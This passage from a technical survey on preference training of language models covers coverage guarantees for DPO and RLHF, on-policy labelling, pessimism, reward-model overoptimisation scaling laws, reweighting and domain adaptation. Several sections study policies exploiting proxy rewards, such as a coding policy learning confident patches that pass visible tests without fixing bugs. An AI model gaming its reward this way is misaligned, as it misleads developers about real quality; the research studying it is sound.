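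The sampling method avoids this because it maximises the reward model's score minus $\beta$ times the KL, and the policy it produces must do at least as well on that objective as the reference policy. If every score lies between $-R'$ and $R'$, the score can rise by at most $2R'$, so the KL can't exceed $2R'/\beta$. In the Git example, the two policies that DPO can't distinguish have KLs of 0.69 and 3.89 nats from the reference. The second policy's penalty is 0.32 larger, so the sampling method would choose it over the first only if the reward model scored guides at least 0.36 higher than the sentence version.

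This argument requires bounded scores. Song and colleagues note that the same counterexample would defeat RLHF if a reward model could give an unseen response an unlimited score, but that developers normally clip or normalise scores. The guarantee can also be very weak. With $R'=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the KL limit is 20 nats, and the trained policy can make a response up to $e^{20}$ (about 485 million) times as likely as the reference does. The bound is multiplied by this factor, which makes it too loose to show that any real dataset is enough.

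### New labels on each round's responses

The sampling method in that comparison uses no new human labels. Kim and colleagues analyse the case where the current policy writes each batch and raters label it. Their policies have the form

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\theta^\top\phi(x,y)},$$

where $\phi$ is a known list of $d$ features. They assume that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and that some $\theta^*$ within distance $R$ of the reference gives exactly the target policy. The error $\varepsilon$ is the distance between the learned $\theta$ and $\theta^*$. $C(r)$ is the worst coverage of the target by any policy within distance $r$ of it, using the feature-covariance version of coverage, and $C=C(R)$ is the value that the first round may face.

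Their lower bound applies to any learner that sees only pairs from the initial policy. With $n$ such pairs, there is always a problem on which the expected error is at least of order $\sqrt{C/n}$, so an error of $\varepsilon$ requires at least order $C/\varepsilon^2$ labels. In the hard problems, the target uses all responses about equally, but the initial policy hardly ever writes some of them, so most labels carry no information about the rare ones. The bound also applies to fitting a reward model to the $n$ pairs and then running PPO, because those pairs are still the only source of information about people's preferences. If another model wrote the dataset, that model's coverage replaces $C$.

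New labels change this because each batch improves coverage for the next, since a policy closer to the target generates more of the responses that matter. After round $k+1$, the policy is within $r_{k+1}$ of the target, where $r_{k+1}^2$ is proportional to $C(r_k)/n$ for a batch of $n$ pairs. To show how quickly this works, we set all constants to 1, start at $R=3$, label 1,000 pairs per round, and use the crude estimate $C(r)=e^{2r}$.

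| Stage | Distance from target | Coverage number for the next batch |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 403 |
| After round 1 | 0.64 | 3.6 |
| After round 2 | 0.060 | 1.13 |
| After round 3 | 0.034 | 1.07 |

On the same scale, 3,000 pairs from the initial policy would leave an error of 0.37, and matching 0.034 would take about 358,000.

In total, the fixed dataset needs at least order $C/\varepsilon^2$ labels. If $\beta$ is about $1/R$, on-policy labelling needs, up to logarithmic factors,

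$$\max\!\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\;C\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

So the multiplier on $C$ falls from $1/\varepsilon^2$ to roughly $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. At $\varepsilon=0.01$ these are 10,000 and about 4.6.

That comparison overstates the likely saving, because the on-policy total also contains $R^2/\varepsilon^2$, which doesn't shrink with better coverage. With $R=3$ and $C=403$, the totals are about 4 million and 90,000, a factor of 45. Both figures omit large constants. With ten features, the formula for the batch size contains a factor of at least 280,000 before accounting for coverage, so these expressions are unsuitable for setting a labelling budget. On-policy labelling also still needs coverage at the start, because without at least order $C$ pairs in the first batch, the policy may never write the responses worth learning about.

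The analysis suggests how to divide a budget. If $C(r)$ grows faster than the square of $r$, Kim and colleagues can shrink the batches from round to round to improve coverage, then finish with one large batch for precision.

Their experiments are consistent with this, though they used a reward model to label the responses. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO and measured its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark with an AI judge. The win rate was 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% after successive rounds of training on fresh responses, compared with 41.3% after three passes over fixed data. Fresh responses therefore gave a worse result than fixed data after the first round, but a better one after the second and third.

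### A designed sampler that needs two rounds

A developer can choose informative responses in advance instead of waiting for the policy to write them. Kim and colleagues do this with a G-optimal design, a method from experimental statistics for choosing where to measure so that the largest uncertainty in any prediction is as small as possible.

If length is the only feature and the Git answers have lengths 0, 1 and 2, the optimal design takes half its responses from the shortest kind and half from the longest. The largest squared distance from the mean, divided by the variance, is then 1. For a dataset with 50% bare commands, 45% sentence versions and 5% guides, this ratio is 6.05, because guides are rare and far from the mean. With $d$ features, the lowest achievable value is $d$.

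For preferences, the method first computes a design over responses for each prompt and then a distribution over prompts. Neither step needs labels. In each of two rounds, half the pairs come from the current policy and half from the design. The pairs from the design in round 1 make the first updated policy cover the target well. The pairs sampled from that policy in round 2 then make the final estimate accurate on the responses the target produces. The batch size is of order $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors, and no longer depends on $C$.

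This is the most encouraging theorem for a developer who can run only a few labelling rounds, because raters could label the designed comparisons before training starts. But the algorithm has to solve a design problem for every prompt over all possible responses. Nobody can do that for free text, so in practice the algorithm would have to use a limited pool of candidate responses and features from an existing model. The theorem doesn't account for the loss from either substitution.

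### Pessimism about poorly covered responses

If no new labels are available, a developer can make the policy avoid what the old ones don't cover. This approach, called pessimism, lowers each response's score by an estimate of its uncertainty:

$$\hat r(x,y)=r_{\mathrm{fit}}(x,y)-c\,\Gamma(x,y),\qquad \Gamma(x,y)=\sqrt{(\phi(x,y)-\nu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\phi(x,y)-\nu)}.$$

Here $r_{\mathrm{fit}}$ is the reward fitted to the labels, $\nu$ is the feature vector of a baseline, and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. The matrix $\Sigma$ adds up the feature differences in the labelled pairs, so the uncertainty stays large in any direction in which the pairs never differed.

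Suppose a reward model uses two features, length and the presence of headings, and is fitted to 1,000 pairs that compare the bare command with the sentence version. The responses in each pair differ in length but never in headings. The fitted rewards are 0 for the bare command, 1 for the sentence version and, by extrapolation, 2 for the guide. With the bare command as the baseline and a standard regularisation term of 1 in $\Sigma$, the uncertainty is 0.03 for the sentence version and 1.00 for the guide, nearly all of it from the headings. With $c=2$, the scores become 0.94 for the sentence version and about 0 for the guide. The guide's share, which rose to 99.8% in the earlier example, falls below two in a million under these scores.

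Xiong and colleagues prove a guarantee for a version that applies the penalty to the policy's average features. Against any comparison policy $\pi$, the trained policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies, with high probability,

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\le 2c\,\big\|\mathbb{E}_{x}[\phi(x,\pi)]-\nu\big\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}.$$

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the comparison policy alone. So to compete with a good policy, a dataset only has to cover that policy, whereas DPO's guarantee required it to cover all policies. If $\nu$ is the reference policy's average features, the bound for the reference policy is zero, so pessimistic training does no worse than the reference policy, however poor the dataset.

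Song and colleagues conjecture that the KL penalty in ordinary RLHF isn't enough to give a guarantee from coverage of a single policy, because a small average KL still allows enormous probability ratios on rare responses.

The response-by-response version is easier to use. PPO can train on the lowered scores directly, and for DPO Xiong and colleagues show that the penalty becomes a margin inside the loss, equal to the preferred response's uncertainty minus the rejected one's. A win by an uncertain response then raises its probability less. But the proofs require a reward that is linear in known features, and Xiong and colleagues call uncertainty estimation for neural networks an open problem. The usual substitute, disagreement among several reward models, doesn't detect errors that all the models share. Pessimism also has a drawback that grows with coverage gaps. If people do prefer guides,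 the policy above will never write enough of them to reveal that preference.

### Hybrid methods

Two different approaches are called "hybrid". One adds fresh responses to a fixed dataset but no new labels. Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), from Song and colleagues, keeps the DPO loss on the old pairs and samples from the current policy only to measure and penalise its KL from the reference model, which DPO alone doesn't adequately control. When a 2.8-billion-parameter model was trained to summarise Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred HyPO's output in 50.5% of comparisons and DPO's in 44.4%, and the KL was 49 nats with HyPO and 69 with DPO. HyPO still did worse than published PPO results, so controlling the KL doesn't account for the whole benefit of sampling.

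The other approach adds new human labels. Xiong and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 2, whose developers started with about 1.5 million open-source pairs, collected about 1.4 million new ones, and kept using the old pairs throughout. In the corresponding theorem, each new pair compares a response from the newest policy with one from the reference policy. If the old data cover the difference between the target and the reference, and the old and new datasets are of similar size, reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ in $J$ takes on the order of $(d^2+dC_{\mathrm{cov}}^2)/\varepsilon^2$ labels, where $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$ measures that coverage. The full expression also includes a factor that grows with the size of the rewards.

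When the old data are poor, a second policy can explore by writing the responses whose comparison with the newest policy's responses is most uncertain, within a limit on how far it may stray. The order then drops to $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ with no requirement on the old data, but such a policy is hard to construct for a neural network. Both theorems also require the number of rounds to grow slightly faster than the number of features. With 100 features, that is about 650 rounds, or more than twelve years of weekly batches. Results like these show what is possible in principle, but they don't account for the delay between rounds.

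### Does sampling from a learned reward model add information?

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) uses the data-processing inequality from information theory to explain why a reward model's scores add no information about preferences beyond what the original labels contain. Under this inequality, no computation on data can add information about their source. Given the reward model, one could in principle compute its best policy without drawing a sample.

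They also prove an equivalence. If reward models and policies can express exactly the same preferences, and both training steps find the exact optimum, then fitting a reward model and optimising it gives the same policy as fitting the policy directly. Write $\mathcal{R}(\Pi)$ for the rewards that the policies in $\Pi$ imply through their log-probabilities. Then

$$\mathcal{R}=\mathcal{R}(\Pi)\;\Rightarrow\;\hat\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}}=\hat\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}},$$

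whatever the coverage and however many labels there are. With a reference policy, the result also requires that $\Pi$ contain the optimal policies. This doesn't contradict the separation between global and local coverage. Song and colleagues limit the reward model's scores but not the scores that DPO implies, so their two methods search different sets.

In practice, a gap remains between offline and online training. Swamy and colleagues compared offline DPO with adding a second stage, in which the policy wrote 25 summaries per prompt, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst. Both used the same starting checkpoint, human labels and optimiser. The second stage raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, by 10 to 12 points at every dataset size they tried. Nearly tripling the training set with extra prompts barely helped, so the number of machine-labelled pairs didn't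 explain the gain.

Their explanation is that judging is often simpler than writing. A short rule, such as preferring commands that keep the user's uncommitted changes, can rank thousands of Git answers, whereas a policy has to produce the right command for each situation. If training tends to find a simple reward model when one fits, the second stage searches only the policies that are best under some simple reward, while DPO has to search all policies using the same few labels. Sampling is then a practical way to do the narrower search.

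If the explanation is right, the gain should vanish when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this twice. With two-word summaries, which need little planning, the second stage added about one point at most. They then scored summaries by word overlap with a hidden human-written one, so judging perfectly would require already knowing the hidden summary, and the gain disappeared. Both results support the hypothesis, but they come from small models on one summarisation task, and other differences between the tasks could have contributed. The hypothesis also implies that offline training would catch up given enough human labels, but they saw no sign of this within the dataset they used.

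### Who supplies the new labels

These results appear to conflict mainly because researchers disagree on whether PPO with a frozen reward model counts as online. Matching each result with its source of labels removes most of the conflict.

| Result | New responses | Source of new labels | Reason for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, local coverage | Yes | Reward model fitted to old labels | Limits the policy's distance from the reference |
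| Swamy and colleagues, simple judges | Yes | Reward model fitted to old labels | Narrows the search to simpler rewards |
| Xiong and colleagues, pessimism | Not required | None | Avoids poorly covered responses |
| Kim and colleagues, on-policy DPO | Yes | The true preference distribution | Adds information where the policy now writes |
| Xiong and colleagues, exploration | Yes | People | Adds information where uncertainty is greatest |

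The first three make better use of the fixed dataset, but the lower bound of order $C/\varepsilon^2$ still applies to them. Only the last two can improve on it. Kim and colleagues also prove that when a reward model scores each round's responses, the error can fall in proportion to $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$, because scores don't have the randomness of individual choices. But more rounds can't reduce the error below the reward model's own error.

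Fresh sampling with the existing reward model is therefore the developer's natural first step, since it needs computation but no new labels. If the policy still goes wrong on responses that raters never compared, the developer should send those responses to raters.

### Assumptions that deployment breaks

The main theorems assume that the model class contains the true reward. A coding assistant's reward model, for example, may be unable to represent the difference between a patch that passes the visible test and one that fixes the bug. Kim and colleagues say that when this assumption fails, their results hold with an extra error term, which doesn't shrink as more labels are collected. A reward model that fits one policy's responses well may also need different parameters to fit the next policy's, a problem that researchers can observe by using simulated raters.

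Disagreement among raters is another difficulty. Suppose raters split equally among three rankings of the Git answers, from best to worst: bare command, sentence version, guide; sentence version, guide, bare command; and guide, bare command, sentence version. Two thirds then prefer the bare command to the sentence version, two thirds the sentence version to the guide, and two thirds the guide to the bare command. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison gives all three answers the same reward, so it predicts 50% for every comparison. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that the model isn't reasonable for labels pooled across raters and suggest models that predict each comparison directly. The multi-round proofs also assume that the same preferences generate the labels in every round, which rules out judgement shift.

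Finally, the guarantees measure error over one fixed distribution of prompts. Even if the dataset perfectly covers answers to short chat questions, the developer has no bound on the error for a request with a folder of source files and a failing test. The designed sampler chooses its own prompts, but the final policy is still evaluated on the original distribution. A proof for the coding assistant would require either coding prompts in the dataset or an assumption that the features that predict preferences in chat predict them equally well in code.

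## Experiments with simulated raters on how reward models fail as the model changes

Proofs put bounds on a reward model's error, but they don't establish how far a policy can move before its answers get worse. Finding that point by experiment requires measuring true quality at many stages of training. Human labels would cost too much, because the differences between stages are small, so each stage needs many judgements. Researchers therefore usually use a model as the rater.

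### A large model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a large, fixed reward model. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised a policy against one of these smaller models, and scored the policy's responses with the large model throughout training. The policy never trained on the large model's scores, so those scores could stand for true quality.

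The experiment used GPT-3 models and the InstructGPT prompts. The simulated rater had 6 billion parameters, and the small reward models had between 3 million and 3 billion. In each pair, the rater chose the response it scored higher, with no random error. Gao and colleagues trained the reward models on 90,000 of the 100,000 comparisons. They rescaled the rater's score, called the gold score, so that the starting policy averages 0 and a gain of 1 is one standard deviation.

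### The rise and fall of the gold score

Let $d$ be the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. The average gold score followed one formula under best-of-$N$ sampling and another under reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\mathrm{BoN}}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, $a$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $b$ sets how fast further optimisation reduces the gain. With $a=1$ and $b=0.25$, for example, best-of-$N$ reaches its highest gain, 1, at 4 nats and has lost all of it by 16 nats. Overoptimisation is this fall in quality while the small reward model's own score keeps rising.

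For best-of-$N$, the divergence depends only on $N$ and equals $\ln N-(N-1)/N$, so picking from 1,000 responses gives a divergence of 5.9 nats. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$N$ formula using data up to $N=1{,}000$, then tested its predictions with $N$ up to 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable near zero divergence, where its slope is infinite.

They trace the two constants to different errors. Suppose the reward model's score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Half of any increase in the score is then a real gain in quality, and the other half comes from selecting responses whose noise happens to be high. This slows improvement but never reverses it. They attribute the fall in true quality mainly to response shift, as when a reward model keeps rewarding length after longer responses have stopped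 being better.

Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so their gains lasted longer. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but going over the same comparisons four times did not change it. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL for policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, though the larger policy started from a higher score and gained less.

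### KL penalties and repeated labelling

Developers use the KL penalty partly to prevent overoptimisation, but in these experiments it only stopped the policy earlier on the same curve of gold score against KL. At any given KL, the penalty raised the small reward model's score without changing the gold score, which widened the gap between apparent and true quality. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be especially sensitive to training settings.

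The number of nats that is safe for one method is also a poor guide to what is safe for another. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-$N$ for the same gain, and it began to overoptimise at a higher KL. The two methods looked more alike when plotted against the reward model's score, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

The formula also gives a prediction for repeated labelling. If training covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal steps, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score is

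$$d\,(a-b\ln d+b\ln k).$$

Using $k$ rounds instead of one adds $b\,d\ln k$, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. This assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round add up. Gao and colleagues did not test either assumption, and they expect the formula to fail when the steps become very short. Fresh labels don't recover what the policy loses to noise in the reward model, because that loss is part of $a$.

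### DPO overoptimises as well

DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but its results show the same rise and fall. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They compared DPO with two related methods that use different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, at seven strengths of the KL constraint. GPT-4 judged the summaries against those in the dataset.

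Under all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as KL increased. When the constraint was weak, the 6.9-billion-parameter models often performed best after training on only a quarter of the data. The smallest models began to overoptimise almost at once, and IPO overoptimised least of the three methods. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as the formula, so the data don't show that the logarithmic form is the right one.

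For DPO and SLiC, neither the training loss nor the accuracy at predicting the preferred response tracked the win rate. The likelihood of the preferred responses fell while quality was improving and kept falling while quality declined, so a developer can't use that fall to tell whether quality is improving or declining.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the loss not constraining responses outside the dataset, which is the same gap found in the proofs. In a small artificial task with a single preference pair, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that weren't in the data.

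This design is less clean than Gao and colleagues' because people supplied the training labels but GPT-4 judged the results. Some of the decline could reflect differences between human and GPT-4 preferences.

### A limit on what $M$ comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues found that more labels help, but found no simple rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. It has a large set of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. Raters compare $M$ pairs, chosen without knowledge of the rewards. The policy then picks among the relevant responses, but its average KL divergence from the starting policy may not exceed $K$. Its expected gain in true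 reward, $\Delta$, satisfies

$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The bound combines two separate limits. The first comes from the divergence budget. The starting policy chooses independently of the rewards, and for any $t>0$, a policy within $K$ nats of it gains at most $K/t+t\sigma^2/2$. This is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

The second limit comes from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. Because the rewards are independent, the labels carry no information about any other response. The policy therefore can't do better than pick the best of those $2pM$ responses, and the best of that many normal draws is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1+2pM)}$ above the mean. A larger divergence budget cannot raise this limit.

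If 1% of responses are relevant to a prompt ($p=0.01$), then 10,000 comparisons give $\ln(201)$, or about 5.3 nats, and a gain of at most $3.3\sigma$. With 100,000 comparisons, the figures are 7.6 nats and $3.9\sigma$, so ten times as many labels raise the maximum gain by only a fifth.

| Share relevant, $p$ | 10,000 comparisons | 100,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3.0 nats, 2.5σ | 5.3 nats, 3.3σ |
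| 0.01 | 5.3 nats, 3.3σ | 7.6 nats, 3.9σ |
| 0.1 | 7.6 nats, 3.9σ | 9.9 nats, 4.5σ |

A developer can't look up $p$ for a real system. Aouad and colleagues call it a stylised measure of how far labels on one prompt help with another, and a tenfold error in $p$ changes the answer as much as a tenfold error in the number of labels. The figures are also upper bounds, not forecasts. The proof that a policy can come close to them uses about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compares every pair. For very large datasets, this comes within a factor of $\sqrt2$ of the upper bound. But with 100,000 comparisons and $p=0.01$, it covers only 447 responses, of which four or five are relevant to any given prompt. Picking the best of so few gains about $1\sigma$, far below the limit of $3.9\sigma$.

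The paper recommends letting the divergence budget grow like $\ln(pM)$, since a larger budget risks overoptimisation. But overoptimisation can't occur in the paper's own model, because the reward model there gives the best possible estimate from the labels, so a higher predicted reward always means a higher true reward on average. As the budget grows, the gain in true reward levels off but never falls. It could fall only if the reward model were systematically wrong.

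### Testing the limit with a 70-billion-parameter rater

Aouad and colleagues then tested the formula's shape with newer models. They used Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, an open 70-billion-parameter reward model, as the rater and tested Qwen3 reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The 1,000 prompts came from a public chat dataset, and about a third were on coding. A fixed policy generated 600 responses to each prompt, which made 300 separate pairs. The training sets ranged from 600 comparisons on 2 prompts to 300,000 on all 1,000.

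For evaluation, the same policy generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For many values of $N$, each reward model selected the response it scored highest out of $N$, and the researchers recorded the highest average gold score across those values. They used the gold scores to find the best $N$. A developer without gold scores might choose an $N$ that is too small or too large, so the recorded gains are optimistic.

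If the number of labels is the limiting factor, the peak score should grow like $\sqrt{\ln M}$. The researchers fitted that curve and three rivals to ten training-set sizes, each with a free starting level and slope. For the smallest reward model and error-free labels, the share of variance explained ($R^2$) was:

| Curve | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\ln M}$ | 0.992 |
| $\ln M$ | 0.990 |
| $\sqrt{M}$ | 0.803 |
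| $M$ | 0.571 |

These results rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$. They barely separate the first two curves, which, if matched at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, differ between those points by at most 4% of the total rise. Statistical tests favoured $\sqrt{\ln M}$ for the two larger reward models with error-free labels, but not for the smallest. Returns diminish quickly on either curve. On the $\sqrt{\ln M}$ curve, two thirds of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons comes by 30,000.

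Real raters make errors, so the researchers repeated the experiment with a simulated rater that chose randomly according to the Bradley–Terry model, which flipped 33.6% of the labels. The 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter reward models still followed the same general curve, with $R^2$ between 0.947 and 0.963, though $\ln M$ fitted slightly better than $\sqrt{\ln M}$ for the smaller model. The flips were mostly on pairs with similar scores, where a wrong label matters little, so they were milder than you would expect from their number.

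The good fit doesn't confirm the proof's explanation. In the theoretical model, labels give no information about responses that raters haven't compared, yet the experiment tested reward models only on new responses to new prompts. Each training response also appeared in only one pair. Under the theory's assumptions, the most one could learn about a response from such data is that it won a single comparison, so the gain could never exceed $0.56\sigma$, however many pairs there were. The observed growth must come from reward models learning features that carry over to new text. The gold scores weren't normally distributed either. In four prompts that the researchers examined, low scores were more extreme than high ones.

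The experiment also can't separate the value of more comparisons from the value of more prompts, because every prompt had 300 pairs. The developer of the coding assistant might do better by spreading the same number of labels over many more prompts, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Refitting the reward model to old labels

After the policy changes, the developer can refit the reward model to the old labels and give more weight to pairs that resemble the current policy's responses. Ackermann and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF needs such a correction even with unlimited labels. Their argument assumes misspecification, which means that no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces people's preferences exactly. Training then finds a compromise that is most accurate on the responses common in the dataset, but the current policy's responses call for a different compromise.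 More data from the old distribution won't bring the reward model to that compromise, a failure statisticians call inconsistency.

The three Git answers illustrate this. Suppose people value the command with a sentence at 1 and the other two answers at 0, but the reward model can only score answers in proportion to their lengths of 0, 1 and 2. In the dataset, where 5% of responses are guides, the best fit gives 0.56 points per unit of length, so the guide gets the highest score. The current policy writes guides 60% of the time, and the best fit on its pairs is −0.31 points per unit. Adding more old labels won't turn the first slope into the second unless the developer reweights them.

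Importance weighting recovers the slope of −0.31 from the old labels. The new reward model correctly ranks the command with a sentence above the guide, but it wrongly ranks the bare command above both because it still can't represent a preference for medium length. The developer would need to correct it again once the policy had moved back towards short answers. If the reward model could score the three answers separately, both fits would recover the true rewards and the weights would only add noise.

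Ackermann and colleagues therefore paused policy training after every 100,000 samples to refit the reward model. The simulated rater was an 8-billion-parameter reward model that always preferred the response it scored higher. It also judged the final responses against reference responses from the dataset.

| Task and policy | DPO | Standard reinforcement learning | With two refits |
|---|---|---|---|
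| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The first row is an average over three random seeds, and the others come from single runs. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the summaries, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

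Reweighting may explain little of this improvement, since the change to the KL penalty produced most of the gain in the earlier single-seed comparison. The researchers also varied the exponent on the weights from 0.001 to 0.03, where a larger exponent means a stronger correction. Win rates ranged from 70.0% to 74.4% with no clear trend, compared with 64.4% for PPO. If reweighting caused most of the improvement, a 30-fold increase in the exponent should have had a clearer effect.

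### When reweighting must fail

Reweighting can only change the weight of existing labels, so if no pair in the dataset contains a guide, there are no labels on guides to weight more heavily.

Having too few relevant labels causes a similar failure. Ackermann and colleagues' upper bound on the reward model's error is proportional to the largest weight divided by the square root of the number of labels. If a pair of guides has a weight of 144, the same guarantee requires about 20,000 times as many labels as it would without the shift. In practice, a low effective sample size is a sign of this problem.

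The weights also correct only for response shift. The method assumes that the probabilities of the prompt and the label haven't changed, so they cancel out of the ratio. If the engineers who use the coding assistant disagree with the chat raters about the same two patches, reweighting the chat labels makes the reward model better at predicting the chat raters' preferences, not the engineers'.

### Adapting to unlabelled text

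Another method, DIAL (Wu and Choudhury, 2025, *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*), trains a reward model on labelled source text and unlabelled target text. The target text consists of the new prompts and responses, which a running system produces in large numbers. One part of the model, the critic, learns to distinguish source from target text using the model's internal representations. The rest learns to make the two indistinguishable to the critic while still predicting the source labels. The critic estimates the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance the points of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. Unlike KL, this distance remains finite even when the two distributions have no examples in common.

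The labels in these tests were existing preferences or scores, so the researchers could check accuracy on the target. With English labels from Reddit and unlabelled text in Korean, Thai and Chinese, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 66.1%. A reward model trained on labels in those languages reached about the same accuracy. When the shift was from cleaned-up text to the original Reddit posts, accuracy rose from 67.1% to 70.3%.

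DIAL did less well in the move from short argument fragments to full student essays, which is the test closest to moving from chat to coding. It raised the rank correlation with human essay scores from 0.51 to 0.56, while training on labelled essays gave 0.86. A simpler method, which also trained the model to imitate the preferred source responses, matched DIAL on this test.

Wu and Choudhury also tried DIAL during PPO. They used prompts that sounded harmful but should not always be refused, so they could check objectively whether the policy was right to comply. After each pass, they sampled new responses and adapted the reward model to them without labels. Over three seeds, the policy improved faster and did better on held-out prompts than with a fixed reward model.

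Their theorem bounds the error on the target by the error on the source plus a multiple of the Wasserstein distance between source and target. It assumes that one true reward function applies to both, so it excludes judgement shift. The distance in the theorem is between the texts themselves, so training can't change it. DIAL reduces the distance between their representations, and a small distance there doesn't guarantee that the right examples match up. If chat raters prefer longer answers and engineers prefer shorter patches, the model could align long answers with long patches, leave the critic unable to distinguish the two domains, and then reward the patches that engineers like least. Wu and Choudhury acknowledge this kind of shortcut and suggest more varied target data as a partial remedy.

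### What simulated raters leave out

A simulated rater applies the same scoring function to every pair throughout the experiment, so its labels don't reflect fatigue, changes of opinion or disagreement between raters. The runs with flipped labels added random error around fixed scores. Unlike a lasting change in judgement, that error averages out over many labels. Experiments of this design therefore can't show how a reward model fails under judgement shift.

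The simulated rater and the reward model that imitates it are both language models. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models' scores are substantially correlated, so results may not transfer to human labels. If both models overrate confident patches that don't fix the bug, the gold score rises as the policy learns to write them, and the experiment records an improvement. Such shared errors would make overoptimisation look milder than it is. The experiments could also exaggerate overoptimisation, because Gao and colleagues ran many of their comparisons with a reward model of only 12 million parameters, which captures much less of its rater's preferences than a large one would.

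Aouad and colleagues did not test human preferences or policy training. They used best-of-$N$ and simulated reinforcement learning by reweighting the same 8,192 responses to each prompt. Reweighting limits the divergence to about 9 nats and cannot produce a response outside that sample. A policy whose weights change can diverge further and write answers that the starting policy would almost never produce. Their training and test prompts also came from the same chat dataset, so the developer still lacks a measured curve for a reward model trained on chat and used on code.

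## Training runs that compare fixed datasets with freshly sampled responses

Experiments with simulated raters show how a reward model fails as the policy changes, but not which training data produces a better assistant. To find that out, researchers train the same starting model twice, once on a fixed dataset and once on responses it has just written, and compare the results. Training on fresh responses often produces the better assistant, but not always, and the exceptions help identify when an existing dataset is good enough.

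### The 2024 case for fresh responses

Guo and colleagues made an early case for sampling responses during training. In their method, online AI feedback, a language model labels pairs of responses newly sampled from the policy. The policy learns from each pair with the DPO loss or a similar one, according to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024). *Direct Advantage Regression* reports better results when the annotating model scores each response instead of picking a winner, and finds that the model's scores agree with people more often than its picks do.

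Tang and colleagues investigated why online training did better than offline training. They tested whether the fixed dataset covered too few kinds of response and whether its responses were worse, and found that neither explanation could account for the gap by itself. They also found that offline training made policies better at telling which of two responses people prefer, but not at writing good ones.

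Tajwar, Singh and colleagues argued in the same year that preference training should use on-policy responses even when those responses are far from the best available. *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) summarises the finding as a general preference for methods with on-policy sampling, but its own experiments complicate that finding.

### One dataset and three starting models

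Sun and colleagues trained three models with DPO. Meta had already trained one of them, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on human preferences. The other two, Zephyr (a version of Mistral 7B) and Phi-2 (a 2.7-billion-parameter model from Microsoft), had only been trained to imitate example chats. The fixed data was UltraFeedback, a public dataset from 2023 of paired responses from various models to about 61,000 prompts. For the on-policy data, each model generated two responses to each of the same prompts at the start of a training round.

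Both sets used the same prompts, and PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, labelled both, so only the responses differed. The metric was the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with reference answers.

| Model | Starting win rate | Gain from fixed responses | Gain from on-policy responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 24.6% | +3.1 points | +9.5 points |
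| Zephyr | 8.1% | +12.7 points | +5.6 points |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | +0.2 points | −1.6 points |

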